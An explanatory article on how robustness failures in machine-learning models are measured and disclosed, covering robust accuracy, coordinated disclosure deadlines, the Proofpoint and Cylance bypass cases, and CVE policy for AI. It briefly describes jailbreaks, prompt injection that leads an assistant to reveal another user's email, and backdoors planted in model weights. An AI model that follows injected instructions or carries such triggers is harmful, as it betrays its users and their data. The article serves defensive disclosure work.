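# Disclosing Robustness Findings in Open AI Research Models and in Deployed Systems

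## What robustness findings and vulnerability disclosure are

A robustness finding is evidence that a machine-learning model fails when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling people about a security weakness in software, usually starting with those who can fix it and telling everyone else later. The two come from separate research communities. Machine-learning researchers publish a failure as soon as they have confirmed it, while security researchers mostly keep a weakness quiet until a fix exists or an agreed date arrives.

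Suppose a university group posts an image classifier, including its weights, on a public code site. The classifier assigns each picture a label such as "dog" or "weapon". A student alters some pictures too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier mislabels most of them. Hardly anybody is at risk, because nobody relies on the labels. The group can train a better version, but it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Other researchers need the result soon because some are comparing their own models with this one or building on it.

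Now suppose that a company runs the same classifier as a content filter to keep violent pictures off a service for teenagers, and the same altered pictures get through. The failure is mathematically identical, but people now depend on the classifier's output, and the teenagers are at risk immediately. Only the company can repair the filter, by retraining the model, adding a second check or sending doubtful pictures to human reviewers. The university group may not even know that the company uses its model. The company needs to hear of the failure before anyone who would exploit it.

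### Measuring robustness

Researchers call an altered picture of this kind an adversarial example. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, describe such inputs as ones that "resemble legitimate instances but cause misclassification". The weakness is very general. In a March 2020 note, CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, traced it to gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can start with an input that a network trained this way labels correctly and find a similar one that it labels quite differently. The search took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time in the cases CERT/CC knew of.

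Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks specific to language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of its user.

To report merely that a classifier can fail is therefore to report very little. A robustness measurement states how often it fails and under what conditions, and a usable one has five parts:

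- The model version. A retrained copy under the same name is a different model.
- The test set, meaning the inputs that the attacker starts from.
- The limits on the attacker. A common rule for photographs lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8. The limits also cover whether the attacker can see the weights and how many tries are allowed.
- The attack, which is the procedure that searches for failures within those limits.
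- The success criterion: any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. For a language model somebody also has to decide which answers count as ones it should have refused.

Two figures are comparable only if the parts that are not under study agree.

The usual figure for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the stated limits. For $n$ pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a model $f$,

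$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in T_i}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of alterations that anyone has tried on picture $i$, including leaving it unaltered. The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so taking the minimum means the picture counts as wrong if even one alteration succeeds.

The ideal measure would take the same sum over every alteration that the limits allow, but nobody can try them all. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and letting each value only rise or fall by the full amount already gives $2^{3072}$ pictures. Testers always try a tiny part of the allowed alterations, and the minimum over a part cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy, on that test set, against the best possible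 attacker.

Ten pictures are enough to show it. In the table a tick means that the model labels the picture correctly.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| After attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| After attack B | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| After both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

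The model labels nine of ten unaltered pictures correctly. A team that runs only attack A reports a robust accuracy of 60%. A second team adds attack B under the same limits, and the figure drops to 40%, lower than either attack gives alone. Later attacks can't raise it, because a picture counts as a failure once anyone has found an allowed alteration that makes the model mislabel it. The true robust accuracy could be as high as 40% or as low as zero. Only a mathematical proof that no allowed alteration changes the model's label on a picture it gets right can establish a lower bound above zero.

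Attack success rate measures the same events from the attacker's side, as the share of attack attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants. The rate depends on which attempts are counted. Attack A defeats three of the nine pictures that the model had right, a rate of 33%, but also counting picture 10, which the model had wrong from the start, raises the rate to 40%. The number of tries matters even more with language models, because their answers vary from run to run. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent tries.

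A public leaderboard ranks models by these measurements. Its organisers test every model that researchers submit on the same test set, under the same limits and with the same standard attacks. Each score is an upper bound on the model's robustness, so a stronger attack can lower a model's rank years after the model was released.

This is why researchers usually publish failures at once. While a broken defence ranks near the top of a table, other groups copy it, compare their own work against it and spend months on an idea that does not work. Much of what the field knows also comes from these failures. In 2020, CERT/CC warned that defences which only preprocess the input, or obscure the signal that an attack follows, stop working once the attacker knows about them. Researchers had learned this by publishing attacks on each other's defences in enough detail for others to repeat them.

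### How coordinated disclosure arose

People in software security argued for years over the same choice. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lays out the options. A finder can tell nobody. A developer can warn its customers privately, which is seldom practical for widely used or open-source software. Someone can publish a warning but withhold the technical details. Or the finder can publish everything, often with working attack code and sometimes without telling the developer at all. Advocates of full disclosure hold that users deserve to know what they are running and can then press the developer to act. They also make nearly the same argument as scientists, that other people can reproduce and confirm the weakness.

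Coordinated vulnerability disclosure developed as a compromise between silence and full publication. The finder reports the weakness privately to those who can fix it, and publication follows a fix or an agreed date. CERT/CC has coordinated such reports since its founding in 1988, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It later adopted a fixed deadline, undertaking from 9 October 2000 to publish every vulnerability 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases (CERT/CC, 2000). Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported that the first publications under the rule would come around 20 November.

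Early publication can be dangerous, but CERT/CC supports a deadline because finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel forced to publish on their own to coerce the developer into acting. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, came to favor a deadline for a different reason. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that its researchers had previously let developers choose the date for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Under a 90-day deadline, by July 2025, developers had failed to ship a patch in time for only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities. Project Zero has no comparison group, so this result can't be credited entirely to the deadline, but it does report that one developer's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

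(The vocabulary is slippery here. Project Zero reserves "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for the older arrangement in which the developer sets the date. CERT/CC uses it for the whole process, deadline included, and that is the sense followed below.)

### Roles and steps

Four parties matter most, and CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines each by its task. The finder identifies the weakness. The developer, called the vendor in security, made or maintains the product. The deployer must install the fix or protect its users some other way. A coordinator such as CERT/CC steps in when a report involves several developers, a developer does not respond, or the parties disagree. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a cloud company is often both developer and deployer.

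The process starts with a report detailed enough for the developer to act on. The developer then acknowledges it. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, the American cybersecurity agency and partner agencies in Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States ask for an acknowledgement within two to three business days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

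Next the developer tries to reproduce the failure. Many reports fail at this stage because they leave out something essential or describe a problem the developer already knows about. If a developer declines to fix a problem that Google Project Zero has reported, Project Zero stops treating it as a vulnerability and makes the report public as an ordinary bug, which discourages careless rejections.

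If the failure is real, the developer ranks it against the other problems in its queue and prepares a patch or a workaround. The finder checks that the fix works, and the developer, finder and coordinator then publish what they know. Deployers still have to install the fix, which can be slow. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, points out that a patch that one company hands to another protects nobody until it reaches the user's device.

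During this process, the vulnerability usually gets an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability its own number so that advisories, news reports and scanning tools can all use the same one. For example, CVE-2016-7613 identifies one of the few flaws for which Google extended Project Zero's deadline. Many developers are CVE Numbering Authorities, with the right to number flaws in their own products. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre assigns the number itself when no affected developer has that right, when one declines, or when a case involves several developers and it is unclear who should act.

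### Embargoes

The embargo is the period between the private report and publication. CERT/CC still sets it at 45 days, but publishes sooner when attackers are already using the weakness and later when the fix requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation to meet and sees no benefit in a shorter limit.

Project Zero has long given developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and from 2021 it added a month for users to install the patch. In the examples in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team publishes on day 77 if the developer releases a patch on day 47, and on day 90 if there is still no patch. An embargo need not hide that a weakness exists. Since July 2025 the team has announced each report within about a week, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details.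 Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for instance, a flaw in Apple's macOS reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

These periods are now shrinking. The team dropped the extra month on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the later deadlines as 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, the AI company Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the company's timelines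 open-ended by default. Both AI companies' rules cover flaws they find in other people's software, not what an outsider does with a failure in Claude or ChatGPT.

Disclosure deadlines have become shorter because of rediscovery. An embargo protects users only while few people know about a flaw, and AI tools now lead many people to the same one. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh to report it in six weeks.

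### The conflict between the two traditions

In security terms, a machine-learning paper that describes an attack and links to its code is full disclosure. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, describe papers posted to open archives this way. They read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024, and found that coordinated disclosure was not widely practiced. This is sometimes justified, since a paper about an openly released research model may have no deployer to warn. Some failures become public without anyone measuring them or warning a deployer. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, observe that many jailbreaks are posted directly to social media, and partly blame reporting channels that even experienced AI researchers struggle to find.

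For a scientist, delaying publication holds back knowledge. If the student with the altered pictures waits 90 days for the company to fix its filter, other groups spend those 90 days trusting a classifier the student knows is broken. Security researchers, however, see early publication as a risk to users because attackers move quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by the security firm Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure.

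Google Project Zero has argued that publishing a handful of unfixed bugs barely helps attackers, because a typical report covers only one step of an attack and the rest takes skilled work. This is plausible for the software Project Zero studies, but it applies poorly to jailbreaks, many of which are plain text that anyone can copy.

The case for delaying disclosure is also weak when nobody can use the extra time. CERT/CC notified no vendor when it issued its 2020 note on misclassification, because the weakness lay in a training method rather than in any one product. It later asked whom it could have coordinated with. The inventors of gradient descent had not deployed anything, and nobody had a list of the products that relied on it. People dispute whether such a weakness is a vulnerability, but there was no forthcoming fix to delay publication for.

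## Deciding whether a finding is a measurement or a vulnerability

A finding calls for a private report when people rely on the system that failed, an attacker gains something by making it fail, and somebody can use the warning to reduce the harm. When one of these conditions is missing, the finding is usually a measurement and the finder can publish it. Six questions, asked in sequence, help to apply this rule. Each question has a source, but no single source sets out all six.

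### The questions, in order

1. What exactly did the finder test? It may have been a set of weights on the finder's own computer, a model that a company hosts, or a whole product with filters, tools and accounts around the model. This comes first because it limits what the finding is evidence for. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe a language model that can produce hate speech inside a system whose separate detector blocks it. The model fails and the system does not. The opposite also happens, since an application can be unsafe around a model that works as intended. The finder should record the version, or the date if a hosted service shows no version number, because nobody can reproduce the failure once the company has silently repaired it.

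2. Does anyone rely on it? Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *Position* (the title continues "Mind the Gap"), compare a vision system that confuses red with green in a self-driving car and in a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. The error is the same, but only the car's passengers are in danger. It is hard to show that nobody relies on a popular open-weight model. Developers have adapted the Llama models for medicine, for example.

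3. What can an attacker gain that they could not get otherwise? Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of one missed spam message is nearly useless, and that even thousands of missed messages may only call for new training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy procedure for getting past the filter. They also cite Microsoft's bounty rules, which excluded prompt injection unless it reached another user's privileged information. Someone who makes a chatbot misbehave in their own window has gained little. Someone who makes it read a stranger's email has gained a lot.

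4. Which security property or stated policy does the failure break? Security engineers usually name three properties: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and outputs stay correct) and availability (the system keeps working). Bieringer and colleagues fit attacks on AI into the same scheme. Fooling a classifier damages integrity, for instance, and copying a secret model damages confidentiality. OpenAI (2025) uses these three properties to decide which reports about its products can receive a CVE number. A model that breaks only a promise about, say, demographic bias has a flaw that its developer should hear about, but security staff may have no procedure for it.

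5. Can anyone fix or mitigate it? An embargo is only worth having if somebody can use the time. In its 2020 note on misclassification, CERT/CC recommended training on altered inputs, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out, and placing other defences around the model. Cattell and colleagues are more optimistic about altered pictures and write that simple techniques such as image compression can defeat them. CERT/CC's warning about defences that preprocess the input contradicts this for any attacker who knows that the compression is there, and a finder should not count on it. Still, a deployer can often make an attack harder without touching the model, so the absence of a cure does not settle the question.

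6. Is it new, or an instance of a known class? Bieringer and colleagues argue that there is no need to collect further proof that models can be fooled, because virtually all of them can. Reports also take up scarce time. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* (2026), CISA's vulnerability response team is handling between 360 and 400 cases at once. But a known class can still contain a new and dangerous instance. Everybody knows that locks can be picked, and a method that opens one bank's vault is still news to the bank.

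Asking the questions in this order saves work. If nobody relies on the tested model, and a search for products built on it finds none, a delay would protect no one, so the finder can skip to the last question, the one that matters to other researchers. If people do rely on the system, the finder can use the questions about gain and broken properties to decide whether the finding is a vulnerability, and the questions about repair and novelty to decide what to ask for in the report.

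### Proof Pudding

Proof Pudding is an attack on a spam filter made by Proofpoint, an email-security company. Cattell and colleagues call its entry in the CVE catalogue the first issued for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. According to the CVE Program's record, *CVE-2019-20634*, the filter exposed its scores to outsiders, who could use them to build a copy of the classifier and learn from the copy what kind of mail received favourable scores.

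Most of the questions are easy to answer here. The target was a product in use, its customers relied on it, and a spammer could get more mail delivered. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much more. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine, unaffected by the technique, that scored mail separately for each recipient. The copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not directly use to block mail. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Cattell and colleagues also observe that building a usable copy takes a very large number of scored examples.

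The severity score depends on which property the failure is judged to break. Proofpoint rated the problem 3.7 out of 10, or "low", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale. It counted the leaked scores as a small loss of confidentiality but did not count the spam that might get through as a loss of integrity. Under the published CVSS 3.1 formula, adding a small loss of integrity would raise the score to 4.8, or "medium". The higher score seems fairer, because a filter that an outsider can steer has lost some integrity in the ordinary sense of the word.

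Customers could mitigate the attack without a better model by stopping the filter from attaching its scores to messages, and Proofpoint said this would not make the filter less effective. The company could therefore have acted on a private warning before the method became public. The record lists 8 September 2019 as the last affected date and links to the finders' code and to slides for that year's DerbyCon, a security conference. The American standards agency NIST published the CVE entry on 30 March 2020, more than six months later.

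### The Cylance bypass

On 18 July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, announced that it could make the Cylance antivirus classifier accept malicious files as harmless. Cylance learned of the problem the same day and sent customers an automatic patch on 21 July. CERT/CC published *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) on 1 August, and CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) directed users to that notice.

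Skylight reported success with about 85% of the malicious files it tried, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The gap hardly matters for the decision about disclosure, because an attacker with three malicious files, each with an independent 50% chance, would get at least one through about 88% of the time. CERT/CC concluded that the method took little effort at either success rate and that even unsophisticated attackers could use it.

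The bypass was a vulnerability on every question except the last. CERT/CC described it as an instance of a common weakness in machine-learning algorithms, and AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, lists it under adversarial examples. That did not make customers safer. A criminal who knows that neural networks can be fooled still doesn't know how to fool this one, and Skylight's announcement brought criminals much closer to knowing how.

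SecurityWeek reported that Cylance played down the impact while preparing the update. A commentator in Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* accepted that Skylight had a point but called its disclosure "completely irresponsible". The criticism is mostly right. The method was public for three days before customers had a patch, and a short embargo would have avoided that gap. The publicity may have made Cylance act faster, but Skylight could have applied pressure by giving it a deadline before publishing.

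The patch was also incomplete. Cylance added checks for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the most easily manipulated features. CERT/CC expected these changes to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It advised deployers to add other layers of detection and warned that Skylight's method would probably also find weaknesses in other companies' machine-learning products.

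### A notice with no vendor and no patch

CERT/CC's note VU#425163, the March 2020 notice on misclassification, is a harder case because nobody had tested a particular product. It calls the weakness a vulnerability in an algorithm. For a network $f$, an input $x$ with label $y$, and any other label $y'$, the claim is that an attacker can find an altered input $x'$ such that

$$\|x'-x\|<\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=y'$$

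The definition doesn't set the size limit $\varepsilon$, and the claim can't be true for every limit. An ordinary network's scores change continuously with its input, so when the leading label is clearly ahead, a small enough alteration leaves it ahead. The claim makes sense for alterations that look small to a person but change the network's scores a lot. Even then, it generalises from many successful attacks, and nobody has proved it for all networks.

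The answers to the six questions are correspondingly vague. Many people rely on such networks, but what an attacker gains depends on the application. CERT/CC's examples are a speech recogniser that transcribes words the attacker chose, a face recogniser that names the wrong person, and a Tesla that researchers made change lanes on a closed road. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. The note shows a CVSS score of 0, but every component is blank, which means that nobody scored the weakness, not that it is harmless.

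Such a notice can still be useful. Companies rarely disclose which learning algorithms their products use, so a public notice can reach deployers whom a finder would not know to contact privately. Those deployers can then test their own models with the free attack tools that CERT/CC lists, and avoid making a classifier the only barrier against someone with a motive to fool it. The notice also gives later finders a reference number for the general weakness, so they can focus their reports on what is specific to a particular product.

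A deployer cannot learn from a general notice whether a given product is affected, or when it is safe again. If the finder has broken a company's product, a general notice is therefore a poor substitute for a report to that company.

Of these three cases, only the spam filter received a CVE number, and the filter's maker rated the severity low. The antivirus bypass, which worked on at least half of the files tested, received none. A missing CVE number is therefore weak evidence that a failure is harmless.

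### Does the mechanism matter?

One school judges a finding by its outcome. If an attacker can break a system's security, the system has a vulnerability, whether the cause is a programming mistake or a statistical pattern in a trained model. CERT/CC's two notes follow this approach, as does the CVE definition that Cattell and colleagues quote, which requires an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability and does not mention how the weakness arose. Many practitioners also think this way. Bieringer and colleagues cite interviews in which people who work with machine learning did not distinguish between copying a model through repeated queries and copying its file, either of which meant that the company had lost its model.

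Judging by outcome could make every neural network count as vulnerable, because models make mistakes by design and an attacker who searches long enough will find some. The word "vulnerability" would then no longer help anyone decide which system to repair first. The answer is to judge the outcome in a particular system, with a particular attacker in mind. A classifier that mislabels apples is then judged differently from one that steers a car, even though their networks share the same weakness. CERT/CC did roughly this when it published a separate note on Cylance, with a patch date and advice for Cylance's customers. The objection is strong, however, against CERT/CC's general note on misclassification.

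Cattell and colleagues propose a separate category, the flaw, which they define as "any unexpected model behavior" outside the intent and scope of the model's design. They also propose a process for handling flaws, modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The developer first publishes an extended model card, a document that describes what the model is for. Its intent section contains a mission statement and, where possible, numbers. Its scope section lists the known problems that the developer will not or cannot fix within about a year. The same behaviour can then be a flaw in a finished chatbot but not in a base model released for others to build on, because the developer promises much less for the base model.

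A finder submits example inputs and outputs and argues that they violate the card. The developer checks that the examples are real, then decides whether they fall within the card's scope and contradict its intent. It may also reject the report if the examples are statistically unrepresentative. The finder can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which may ask for the developer's confidential data and rule without publishing it. In ordinary software disclosure, a finder whom the developer turns away can only go public and campaign.

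The statistics matter. One of their sample cards promises that a malware detector will miss no more than 10% of malicious files. On 1,000 randomly chosen malicious files, a detector that just meets the promise will miss about 100, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000\times 0.1\times 0.9}\approx 9.5$$

A finder who counts 110 misses has found nothing unusual. One who counts 150 has a strong case, because that is more than five standard deviations above the expected count, but only if the finder also reports how many files were tested.

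This test works well for ordinary errors but badly for attacks. The card's claim covers the files that customers actually receive. Skylight's 85% was for deliberately altered files, and Cylance's average miss rate could stay the same until criminals start using the method. If a card stated only averages, such a bypass would count as normal behaviour. Developers would also have to state robustness under attack and the attacker's limits, as researchers do when they report robust accuracy.

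A deeper objection to the proposal is that the developer writes the standard by which others judge it. One of the sample scope statements excludes a known way of hiding malware from a detector because the developer has no plans to address it. Customers remain exposed to the flaw even though it no longer counts as one. Cattell and colleagues have two replies. A public exclusion at least warns customers not to depend on the model for that purpose, and a "common use" rule would bring popular but unplanned uses within scope, with the panel judging borderline cases. The second reply depends on a panel with real authority over developers. On AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* page, Cattell describes the process as untested, with parts of it to be tried at a hacking event, the second Generative Red Team. Until such a panel exists, a finder can cite a model card in support of a report but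 shouldn't accept an exclusion as proof that nobody is at risk.

Bieringer and colleagues go further and argue that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". They list seven differences between the two fields:

- Companies keep models and data secret, so outsiders often cannot inspect or reproduce a failure.
- Weaknesses are largely independent of the model and already known.
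- Attacks work through individual inputs, so there may be far more incidents than there are bugs in ordinary software.
- Reliable defences are rare for large models.
- It may be impossible to tell whether bad data, reused weights or faulty code caused a failure.
- People reuse the same model for very different purposes.
- Attackers can often reach the same goal through the model or through conventional hacking.

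Reporting schemes for AI accidents don't fill the gap either. The OECD's common reporting format has 29 fields for describing an incident, but none covers the attacker's identity or abilities.

They propose that reports instead give evidence of which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice, because the weaknesses themselves are already known. They would also replace many individual disclosures with "disclosure datasets", in which organisations pool harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that developers can prepare for each release. A company that cannot share its model could demonstrate the same failure on a public one. An independent body would receive the reports, check that the public demonstration was faithful to the original, and keep the company's name confidential.

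The early cases are evidence against calling disclosure "doomed". Cylance issued a patch in three days, and Proofpoint told its customers which setting to change. Disclosure succeeds if it makes a particular system harder to attack before more attackers learn how, and it did that for Cylance's customers despite a clumsy start. Bieringer and colleagues could answer that neither company removed the underlying weakness, and CERT/CC's doubts about the Cylance patch support them, but conventional security has never required a fix to eliminate a whole class of weakness. Their argument is much stronger against long embargoes for failures that nobody can mitigate, and they concede that it is still unclear how to disclose those failures responsibly.

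Under all of these positions, it is better for a finder who has broken a filter that people depend on to tell the company before the public. The positions differ mainly on flaws that break no security property and on weaknesses too general for any company to repair.

### What the CVE Program says about AI models

The CVE Program has been working out when AI problems should receive CVE numbers. In January 2025 its AI Working Group was drafting a document on the question (CVE Board, 2025), and a program update that month described a survey and an effort to set "guardrails" for assignment (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and faults in how software loads model files. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). Board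 members wanted the draft to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe the CVE catalogue as covering publicly disclosed cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Lower robust accuracy on a research model does not by itself fit that description. Under separate CVE Program guidance on using AI to process reports of software bugs, those who assign CVE numbers should refuse one when the vulnerable installation is unsupported or "lacks meaningful real-world security relevance". That guidance was not written for failures of AI models, but the same test would exclude most results on models that nobody deploys.

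Chip maker NVIDIA wants a stricter rule, under which CVE numbers go to applications and to the software that loads models, and almost never to weights. It argues that when a jailbreak succeeds, the model has only applied its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit the hostile request. The rule is sensible for deciding where to send a report on a chatbot. It fits Cylance less well, because the classifier was most of the product, and it doesn't help people who download weights and run them without an application. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model in which someone planted a hidden trigger during training, because the altered weights are a specific file that people can identify and avoid.

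Existing entries mostly follow the application rule. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities under the weakness class for prompt injection, defined as a fault in how a product builds its prompts. The most recent, from October 2026, affects GitLab, a software development platform. A logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and potentially trigger unintended commands. GitLab fixed it in numbered releases, as it would any other bug. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorts CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 and separates supply-chain problems from attacks on the AI itself.

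Here is how the six questions sort eight typical findings.

| Finding | Answers that decide it | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger attack lowers the robust accuracy of a research classifier | The finder tested local weights, and a search turns up no users | Publish the measurement |
| The same altered pictures get past a company's content filter | People rely on the filter, and the company can add a second check | Report privately to the company, then publish |
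| A spam filter misses one message | Occasional errors are normal, and nobody can cause this one at will | Send the developer an ordinary error report |
| A base model answers harmful requests, and its card states that it has no protections | The behaviour is within the stated limits | Publish the measurement, after checking for products built on the model |
| A web page makes a company's AI assistant reveal another user's email | The attacker gains access to someone else's secrets | Report privately to the company and ask about a CVE number |
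| A model file runs hostile code when somebody opens it | The loading software or file format is at fault | Report privately to the maintainers of that software |
| Somebody has planted a hidden trigger in downloadable weights | Anyone who uses that particular file is exposed | Report privately to the developer and the hosting site, and ask about a CVE number |
| Every model trained in a certain way shares a weakness | No single company can repair it | Ask a coordinator to publish a general notice |

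## Publishing a result on an openly released research model

A finder who breaks an openly released research model, and finds no product that depends on it, does not need to wait for a fix before publishing. The main risk is that the result is wrong. A mistaken correction can discredit a sound idea and harm the people who proposed it, and other researchers may repeat the error for years. Most of the procedure therefore consists of checking the result.

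### The procedure

1. Fix the model version and the attacker's limits. The finder should download the weights that the authors tested and record a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. The limits have to match the authors' claim, and small differences count. In 2020 the website of a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, carried notes beside several models that used a limit of about 7.9 out of 255 instead of 8.

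2. Reproduce the authors' number. A finder who runs the authors' own attack and gets 60% where they reported 67% has a different set-up, and should find the difference before trying anything new. The choice of test pictures is one possible cause. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's software page, give a demonstration in which a model with a listed robust accuracy of 59.53% scores only 52% against a cut-down version of the standard attack. The weaker attack seems to do better because the demonstration uses only 50 pictures, and a score from so few can easily land 7 points away from the score on the full test set. With language models the definition of success is often to blame. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce the success rates that the inventors of jailbreaks had reported. Some studies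 count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require one that fulfils the harmful request.

3. Run an attack adapted to the defence. Standard attacks usually follow the gradient, the signal that shows which small changes to a picture would increase the model's error. Because some defences only garble this signal, the finder has to study how the defence works and choose an attack that takes account of it. Unless the stated limits cap computing time, a failure counts however long it took to find. Time matters if the finder also claims that the new attack is better than older ones. AttackBench, a ranking of attacks that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes, gives every attack the same computing budget for this reason.

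4. Keep the failing inputs. For each altered picture the finder saves the number of the original in the test set, the correct label and the wrong label that the model gave. For a language model the record is the prompt, the full answer and the judgement that the answer was unsafe.

5. Send the authors the result, the failing inputs and the code, and tell them the date on which publication is planned.

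6. Publish the result or submit it to a leaderboard, stating which version it concerns and what the authors replied.

Contacting the authors before publishing helps catch mistakes. They know which settings their code needs, and can often see at once that a finder has loaded the wrong file or skipped a step in preparing the images. Contacting them is also a courtesy, because they will have to answer questions once the result is out. The finder isn't under an embargo, because there are no known users to protect. Two weeks is a reasonable time to wait for a reply. If the authors don't reply, or object without pointing to a mistake, the finder can publish on the planned date and report any objection.

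### A worked correction

Suppose that a research classifier has a listed robust accuracy of 67% on 10,000 test pictures, with each colour value allowed to move by at most 8 out of 255. Earlier attacks have defeated 3,300 pictures, counting those that the model got wrong unaltered, and 6,700 survive. The finder needs to attack only the survivors. A new attack finds allowed alterations that make the model mislabel 600 of them, so

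$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{6700-600}{10000}=61\%.$$

The 600 altered pictures are the proof, because anyone with the weights can write a short program that compares each one with its original, confirms that no colour value has changed by more than 8, and runs the model to see that the label is wrong. They don't need to run the attack, understand it or trust the person who wrote it. Mistakes in a few pictures change the result only slightly. If 12 of them break the limit, perhaps because of rounding when the finder saved the files, the other 588 are still valid and the robust accuracy is 61.12%.

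No significance test is necessary. Such a test asks whether a difference could have arisen by chance in drawing a sample, but this claim concerns one fixed model and one fixed set of pictures. The model mislabels each of the 600 or it doesn't, and it will do the same tomorrow. Statistics come in only if the finder wants to say something about new pictures of the same kind. Even then the uncertainty is small, because all 600 results changed in the same direction. The standard error of the 6-point drop is

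$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times 0.94}{10000}}\approx 0.24\text{ percentage points},$$

which gives a 95% margin of about half a point.

A correction of this size matters to other researchers. In Croce and colleagues' table for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a model scoring 67% would rank 11th and one scoring 61% would rank 28th. A group choosing a method to build on would probably look at the higher-ranked model and ignore the other.

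The proof is less clear-cut when the model's output is partly random, as it is for most language models and for classifiers that add random noise to each picture. The finder then has to report how many times they tried each input and how many tries succeeded, and anyone who reruns the test will get a slightly different number.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench avoids much of this difficulty by refusing some kinds of model. In the paper that introduced it, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) accept only classifiers that meet three conditions, which the project's software page repeats:

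- The model's output generally responds to small changes in the input, so that there is a gradient to follow.
- The model gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture.
- The model does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture.

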